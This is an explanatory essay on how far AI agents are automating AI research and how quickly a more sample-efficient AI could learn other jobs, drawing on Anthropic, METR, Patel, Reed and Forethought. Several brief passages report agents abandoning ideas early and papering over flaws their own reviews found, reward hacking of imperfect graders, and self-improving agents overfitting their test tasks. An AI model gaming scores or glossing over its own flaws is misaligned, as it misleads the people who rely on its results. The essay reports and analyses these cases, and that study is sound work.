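Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code from chatbots to using agents that write whole files. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

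A more direct measure of research taste compares Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic found that its 2025 models beat people half the time, while Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. This suggests some research judgement can improve without human-like sample efficiency. But making a single good decision is easier than directing a project for months, when early mistakes affect everything that follows.

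Willison (2026) discusses a chart OpenAI published of how much its researchers spend on coding agents. The median researcher spent almost nothing per day in February, about $150 in June and about $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the last jump came when employees got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The rise shows that researchers want to use agents, but it doesn't measure how much faster their research goes. A company might reasonably spend $600 a day to make a highly paid researcher 20% faster.

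The best outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent three months inside Anthropic. According to the economist Noah Smith's summary in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), METR concluded that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration in Anthropic's progress that began in late 2025, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Smith points out that METR relied on Anthropic's own capability index and on data that outsiders can't see.

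In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) had argued in September that there was no sign of acceleration yet. By Smith's account, Naam also said that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short stretches of research, and that each further gain will take exponentially more computation and money. METR's report counts against the first claim, at least for one company. It doesn't settle whether the acceleration will continue, because AI can speed up research a lot without reaching the level at which progress keeps accelerating by itself.

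### Agents against unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on whole research projects. They gave it the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. Claude had six days, a $3,000 budget for running the model, and computing credits for experiments. The original researchers then graded its papers as conference reviewers would.

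The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed servers. The reviewers were impressed by the reading the agents had done and said the agents' first ideas resembled the researchers' own.

The agents went wrong later, when they tested their ideas on tiny datasets and dropped them after poor first results. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half their thinking budget unspent, although their own reviews had never recommended acceptance. When those reviews identified serious flaws, the agents mostly added caveats and kept the same approach.

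These look like the mistakes of someone who has read thousands of papers but never completed a research project. Papers rarely describe the months of dead ends behind them, so models have few examples of when to give up on an idea and when to try harder. A person can learn this from a handful of projects. Weak sample efficiency could therefore explain the failures, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes, such as training that rewards agents for finishing quickly.

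The evidence is limited to two papers, and the reviewers had already answered the questions their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, but both models are older than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended. Much of it may consist of improving a known score, which agents do much better.

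The AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts. If AI can recognise bad research more reliably than it can do good research, companies could use its reviews as rewards in reinforcement learning to train better judgement without many human examples. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

### Patel changes his mind

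In June 2026, Patel left open whether AI systems without human-level sample efficiency could solve the remaining research problems. In November he said they probably could. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said that was most of a decade away.

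In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still says that models' poor learning limits their usefulness at work, and that it is a mistake to think GPT-6 could automate all office jobs. But he claims that AI research is different. In a passage that Smith quotes, he compares it to the mathematics in which AI has recently done so well, where a tireless worker can make many easy gains.

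*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) uses the same image to describe a limit, comparing an agent improving an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. It cites several researchers who think AI so far reaches only the low-hanging ones. In a METR experiment that The Decoder describes, six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. People had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and the agents started from a late, heavily optimised version. With up to $10,000 each, they made only small contributions. If most of the easy gains in a field are gone, persistence won't achieve much until someone finds a new approach.

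Forecasters still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. In a debate Patel hosted in November, Ege Erdil put the chance at about 20% and Daniel Kokotajlo put it at more than 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

### Could automated researchers find a better learner?

Agents may find it easier to improve sample efficiency than to make progress on most research goals, because they can measure it with a single number. In the Slowrun contest, that number is a model's error after training on 100 million tokens, and the first entry cost about $12 to train. A company could run about 800,000 experiments of that size for $10 million, so agents wouldn't need much skill at choosing experiments to find some improvements.

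Agents might find the wrong methods. A method that does best with 100 million tokens may not help a leading model, and testing it at full size is expensive. Predicting web text is only a rough proxy for learning a job from a few examples. Cunningham and colleagues think agents could keep improving benchmark scores without making the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new environments. But they also think a system built to improve such scores might happen to find a very sample-efficient algorithm, and that narrow progress could then quickly become broad.

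Someone would have to design a test that rewards the right kind of learning and is hard to cheat. The agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues lacked the sort of judgement this takes, but human researchers could supply it. The plan may therefore not require fully automated research. A few good researchers could choose the target and check the most promising results at larger scale, while agents do the searching.

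## How quickly could AI learn the rest of the economy's work?

AI companies can make money from automating common office tasks even if their models learn very inefficiently. As Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, they can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions. A person who had to read every public program on GitHub to become a competent developer would not be worth training, because they would reach retirement age before finishing and could work on only one project at a time. A model can do that reading in parallel, and every customer can use what it learned.

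This stops working when too few customers need a skill. Suppose teaching a model one task takes 1,000 practice problems, each costing $1,000 to buy and $2,400 in computation, for a total of $3.4 million. The prices are in line with those Barber and Denain collected, but the number of problems is invented.

| Times customers use the skill | Training cost per use |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | a third of a cent |
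| 1 million | $3.40 |
| 10,000 | $340 |
| 100 | $34,000 |

If each use saves a customer $5, the training pays for itself after 680,000 uses. Invoice reconciliation would easily exceed that number, but preparing slides the way one laboratory likes them never would. A model that needed only 10 practice problems would cost $34,000 to teach and would break even after 6,800 uses. Common tasks are worth automating either way, but a model that needs fewer practice problems makes rarer tasks worth automating too.

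Patel thinks the common tasks of accountants, analysts and software engineers fit this approach. The work of bank tellers and travel agents was predictable enough to automate long before modern AI. But most jobs also include tasks that come up only once. If AI takes over the 80% of an engineer's week spent on common tasks, the engineer can finish five times as much work, but the company still needs someone for the other 20%. Whether the company employs more or fewer engineers depends on how much more software its customers want.

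Patel also notes that the companies pay to build in skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel, which he thinks would be pointless if a human-like learner were close. This is fairly weak evidence that such a learner isn't close, because a company that earns back its $3.4 million in six months should buy the training even if it expects a much better learner in two years.

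### How much recording would be enough?

Forethought's forecast for how quickly AI could learn the rest of the economy's work is about AI that already learns as efficiently as a person, after a software intelligence explosion. Forethought doesn't expect today's methods to be enough. The more efficient AI would still know little about most jobs, because its training would have concentrated on AI research and related subjects such as mathematics and cybersecurity. It would learn those jobs from recordings of people at work. For example, 1,000 people could record 300 years of experience in four months.

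If a person takes *T* years to train, an AI needs *r* times as much experience, and the recording lasts *t* years, then

$$\text{people to record} = \frac{rT}{t}$$

If training a person takes five years and each person is recorded for four months, this comes to 15*r* people. An AI that learns as efficiently as a person needs recordings of 15 people. With 100 times as much data, that rises to 1,500 people, and with 10,000 times as much, to 150,000.

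So the size of the occupation matters a great deal. The table gives the working time needed to collect enough experience if a tenth of the workers in each occupation agree to wear cameras. The last row is for a job held by only one person, who agrees to wear one.

| Workers in the occupation | Human-level learner | Needs 100 times the data | Needs 10,000 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 6 minutes | 10 hours | 6 months |
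| 50,000 | 2 hours | 5 weeks | 10 years |
| 2,000 | 6 days | 2.5 years | 250 years |
| 1 | 5 years | 500 years | 50,000 years |

Data collection hardly limits an AI that needs only as much data as a human to learn a job, except in jobs that very few people do. An AI that needs 100 times as much data could still learn large occupations quickly, but small ones would take it years. One that needs 10,000 times as much could feasibly learn only the very largest occupations.

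The shortest times in the table are misleading because recordings have to last at least as long as a typical project, which may be months for an audit and years for a bridge. Six minutes from each of 100,000 accountants would add up to five years of work, but no recording would show a whole audit. Four months is therefore too short for some jobs, however well the AI learns.

A very inefficient learner would also be limited by how much data it had to process and buy. Five working years is about 10,000 hours, or 10 billion tokens at Patel's estimate of a million tokens per hour of video. An AI that needed 10,000 times as much data would have to process 100 trillion tokens for one occupation, two and a half times as many as Llama 4 Scout's entire training set. If companies paid workers an assumed $10,000 for each recorded year, data for 800 occupations would cost $40 million for an AI that learned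 as efficiently as a person, $4 billion for one that needed 100 times as much data, and $400 billion for one that needed 10,000 times as much. Transformer reports that AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, so they could probably afford the $4 billion.

A year of recorded work may also teach less than a year of practice. An apprentice tries things, gets them wrong and hears why, but a recording shows only what an experienced worker did. If a recorded year were worth a tenth of a practised one, the times in the table would all be ten times longer. With current methods, even the millions of hours of demonstrations that robot companies have collected aren't enough for open-ended work. Two million hours is 1,000 working years, or three times what Forethought's cameras would gather for one job.

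Tom Reed expects data collection itself to be slow. He told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, narrated the work and answered the AI's questions, the first months of data probably wouldn't be enough. Researchers would then need more time to learn how to use this kind of data, and such delays could add several years to the process. Forethought would reply that people learn from messy experience too, so an AI that learns as well as a person could use messy recordings. That addresses the worry about format, but only if such an AI exists.

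### Does a learning method carry over to new work?

AI researchers would develop this learner mostly on digital tasks, so it would have to work on jobs unlike the ones they tested it on. Forethought argues that a learning algorithm can transfer to new domains even though trained language models often do badly outside their training data. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but AlphaZero's learning procedure can master either game. Researchers designed the transformer for text, and it also works for sound, images and robot control. Human learning evolved among hunters on the savanna, and people now use it to study string theory.

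These examples are partly selected, because people remember the methods that spread to many fields. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* notes that adjusting a reinforcement learning method's settings to move it from video games to robotics takes a lot of expertise and computation. The paper presents Dreamer, an earlier relative of Dreamer 4, as a general program that avoids this problem. The human example is also the reverse of what Forethought's argument requires, which is that a method developed mostly on abstract problems will work in the physical world. Human learning evolved through dealing with physical objects and other people, and turned out to work on abstract problems as well.

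Researchers have tested transfer more directly by having computers discover learning rules. In 2020, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* described a rule found using only toy environments that could learn Atari games with non-trivial results. Google DeepMind later found a rule called Disco57 by training on 57 Atari games, then applied it unchanged to other sets of games. A second version, Disco103, was trained on a wider range of games and also did well on games outside its training set. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) used a similar approach to learn a method for adjusting a network's parameters. The method was trained only on runs of 160 steps, but it worked for 100,000 steps on new language tasks, and it also worked on networks for images and graphs.

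So learning methods can transfer between very different digital tasks. None of these experiments included physical work, and a method that transfers may still need more examples than a person would to learn a new task.

Searching for too long can also make a method work less well on new tasks. In *RSI-Opt* (2026), language-model agents repeatedly revised their own approach to training neural networks, guided by three tasks, and the researchers tested the results on others. Performance on the unseen machine-learning tasks peaked early, and the agents then increasingly fitted their approach to the three training tasks.

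Forethought suggests that companies develop a learning method on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones and a few real-world tasks, and repeat until it transfers. For example, they could develop it on mathematics and code, then try it on World of Warcraft or a government's old computer systems. The plan is sensible, but each repetition favors methods that do well on those particular test tasks. A company would have to hold back some tasks until the end to find out whether the method had become more general.

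In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Reed doubts that researchers confined to a data centre could tell which of two learning methods is better without varied real problems to test them on. But AI companies do have some real problems to use, including those their customers bring. His objection is stronger for physical and social work, where real tests are slow and less common.

### Work that nobody has recorded

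Reed argues that automating AI research won't quickly produce superintelligence in other fields. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He expects an isolated AI to keep getting better at its own tests while hardly improving at real work.

Part of Reed's argument is that most work has never been recorded in a usable form. Programmers leave their work behind as text, so a model that predicts the text is practising the job. For most other jobs, the internet contains only descriptions and advice. He compares training on these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary. He says Claude can write persuasively about the card game Dominion but doesn't play it very well. He adds that without relevant data, even a thousandfold gain in sample efficiency would achieve nothing.

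But people also learn most jobs without such records. A new negotiator reads a little, sits in on some meetings, handles a small negotiation and gradually takes on larger ones, all without studying thousands of transcripts. An AI that learned as efficiently could do the same, and it could start in a thousand companies at once. Even where no data existed beforehand, its attempts would produce some.

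This reply accepts much of what Reed says, because the AI still has to learn by doing the job in the real world. Reed mainly argues against the idea that superintelligence could emerge in private and surprise everyone. Forethought also expects AI to need real-world data for each job, so the two mainly disagree about how long the learning would take. Reed is right that it would be long and expensive for an AI that needs 10,000 times as much practice as a person, but an AI that learns as efficiently as a person might learn common jobs in months.

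### Practising in a simulation

AI companies could train models on simulated versions of a job, but Reed thinks the simulations wouldn't reliably show whether the models were improving. Even in programming, he says, software maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that pass the automatic grading on SWE-bench, a widely used test. A simulation of running for president would presumably be much less accurate.

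A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a grader's score *s* is the true quality of the work *q* plus an unrelated error, both normally distributed and measured from their averages. If *σ*<sub>q</sub> and *σ*<sub>e</sub> are the typical sizes of the differences in quality and of the errors, then the expected quality of work with score *s* is

$$E[q \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\,s$$

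If the errors in the scores are as large as the real differences in quality, picking high-scoring work improves quality by only half as much as it raises scores. If the errors are twice as large, quality improves by only a fifth as much. Reward hacking can make the result even worse.

In the preprint *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) give an example of a misleading score. They trained pairs of programs to cooperate, and in one short navigation experiment the team's score rose by 1.07. But when they paired the trained program with its partner's original version, the two scored 0.12 lower than before training. The gain had come from changes in the partner, or from habits that worked only between the two trained programs.

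People also practise with imperfect scores. Pilots use flight simulators and law students argue invented cases. This works because they later correct their habits on the job, and a person needs only a few corrections. An efficient learner could likewise practise in a mediocre simulation and then correct its habits on the job. It would also make fewer attempts in the simulation, so it would be less likely to exploit the grader's mistakes. Reed's objection therefore applies most strongly to methods that need a lot of data.

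### What an AI can learn only from other people

Reed also describes a problem he considers more fundamental and more speculative, which is that some information doesn't exist until people act. Nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until someone offers it to them, so no simulator, however intelligent, can contain the answer. Reed links this to the economist Friedrich Hayek and notes that Ludwig von Mises made the point earlier. He also gives the example of the board game Twilight Imperium, for which he spends weeks planning a strategy that the other players make useless within about five minutes.

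Luo and Li observed something similar in a two-player cooking game. A standard learning method scored 18.49 with the partner it had trained with, but only 2.99 with unfamiliar ones. Another method, Disco103, scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, even though its designers had discovered it using single-player games. So an AI's skill at working with others can depend heavily on who its partners are, but some learning methods cope with unfamiliar partners much better than others.

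Human entrepreneurs learn what customers want by selling them things. An AI could do the same but run many small trials at once, for example by testing prices in a thousand shops. Such trials wouldn't help with a merger or a peace negotiation, which happens once and with particular people. An AI might still handle these better than a person, but it would have to rely on general skill, as people do.

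Reed, crediting Herbie Bradley, notes that the economy's tasks may also change in response to AI, so that older data no longer describes the current work. If rival companies all use AI to set prices, each will keep changing what the others need to learn. A sample-efficient system would adapt faster, but it couldn't finish learning in advance.

### Delays that faster learning can't remove

| Source of delay | What a better learner changes | What remains |
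|---|---|---|
| Few demonstrations | It needs fewer | Whole projects still take time to watch |
| Rare events | It learns from a handful of cases | Someone has to wait for those cases |
| Slow experiments | It needs fewer rounds | Each round takes as long as before |
| Results that take years | It may find early signs of success | Checking the early signs takes years |

Drug development has most of these delays. By the usual industry estimates, a drug takes about ten years to get from its first human trial to approval, and only about one in ten succeeds. If AI became good enough at choosing drugs that half succeeded, a company would need to test about two candidates for each approval instead of ten. That would save a lot of money, but each successful drug would still take about ten years.

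AI could cut some of those ten years. Suppose, as an invented example, that preparing trials and finding patients takes three years, treating and observing them takes five, and analysis and official review take two. If AI made everything but treatment and observation instant, approval would still take five years, because researchers have to wait that long to see whether patients are healthy at five years. For drugs that slow ageing, Transformer suggests the wait could be 60 years, and notes that both sides of the debate mostly accept such delays.

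Sample efficiency still makes a large difference when feedback is slow. If each round of experiments takes ten years and depends on the last, a learner that needs 30 rounds takes 300 years, while one that needs three takes 30 years. Researchers could go faster by measuring an early sign, such as a change in the blood after six months. Three rounds would then take a year and a half. But an early sign is an imperfect score like the ones Reed worries about, and some drugs improve blood test results without helping the patient.

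Rare events cause a different kind of delay, and in driving this affects proving that a system is safe more than teaching it. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless car were exactly as safe as that, its chance of covering *m* miles without a death would be

$$e^{-1.2 \times 10^{-8}\,m}$$

A company would need about 250 million miles without a death to be fairly confident that its cars were safer than average, because cars of average safety would have a 5% chance of driving that far without one. Waymo's cars have covered about 200 million miles. A car that learned to drive in 20 hours would need the same test, but 10,000 cars each driving 50,000 miles a year could finish it in six months. Adding cars shortens the test, whereas a study that has to follow patients for five years takes that long however many patients it enrolls.

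Safety also limits how fast a system can learn from its mistakes. Transformer cites a case study in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that self-driving cars followed a similar path to AlphaZero's but took decades instead of hours, because each round of real driving has to be safe. A more sample-efficient system would need fewer rounds. Physical work also requires machines, so an AI that had mastered plumbing would still have to wait for factories to build enough robots.

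### Would companies share their data?

Many companies would refuse to hand over recordings of their work. Forethought explains that a company's advantage over competitors may come from its private data. If an AI learns from that data and then works for everyone, the company loses that advantage. AI companies currently attract business customers by promising never to train on their data.

Forethought expects money to overcome much of this resistance. If AI can use a business's data to create far more value across the economy than the business could alone, the AI company can offer the owner more than all the profits they expect to make. It could pay in its own shares, for example. But managers may overvalue their data or want to keep running their business.

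A company might also refuse to sell its data because it can earn more as the last one to sell. Forethought illustrates this with three companies that supply bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches and make $1 a year each. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, and the company that held out takes $4 because everyone still needs it. When all three sell, at least one must get less than $4 of the $9, so that company would do better by holding out.

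A contract that takes effect only if all three sign would solve this problem, because a company that refused would stay at $1 instead of getting $3 from an equal split. A company could still demand a larger share by threatening to refuse, and competition authorities might object to such a deal between rivals. Forethought isn't sure how realistic the example is.

Another solution is an exclusive arrangement, in which the AI learns from one company's data and uses it only for that company. The company keeps its advantage, but the AI can't learn from workers at competing companies. Suppose the company has 50 people in a job that takes five years to learn, and all of them agree to be recorded. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person would have enough experience after about five weeks, while one that needed 100 times as much data would take ten years. So exclusive arrangements are practical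 only if AI learns nearly as efficiently as people do, or already knows most of the job from elsewhere.

Such deals could also fail because companies may not trust an AI developer to keep its promises, and employees have little reason to help train their replacements. Privacy law may restrict the use of customers' data. Forethought thinks this is a fairly weak barrier, because companies already share sensitive data with cloud providers and could train the AI inside their own systems, but it expects real delays in heavily regulated industries.

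Forethought still thinks a year would be enough for most work in competitive industries, because once one company in an industry uses AI, the others will find it hard not to. This seems plausible for accounting or advertising, where projects are short and customers can easily switch. A public hospital or a company with no competitors faces much less pressure, and in drug development a year isn't long enough for one set of trials. A reader of the essay also thought gathering data in each field and fitting AI into existing organisations might cause longer delays than Forethought expects.

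Reed thinks that companies and governments with valuable data have much more power than they realise. He suggests that Europe could benefit from its long record of science and industry, even if it has little chance of building the most advanced AI itself. But if data owners refuse to sell, AI companies could enter an industry themselves, build factories, and hire workers to wear cameras and motion sensors on the job. That would be slow and expensive, so a company would probably do it one industry at a time, starting where profits were largest.
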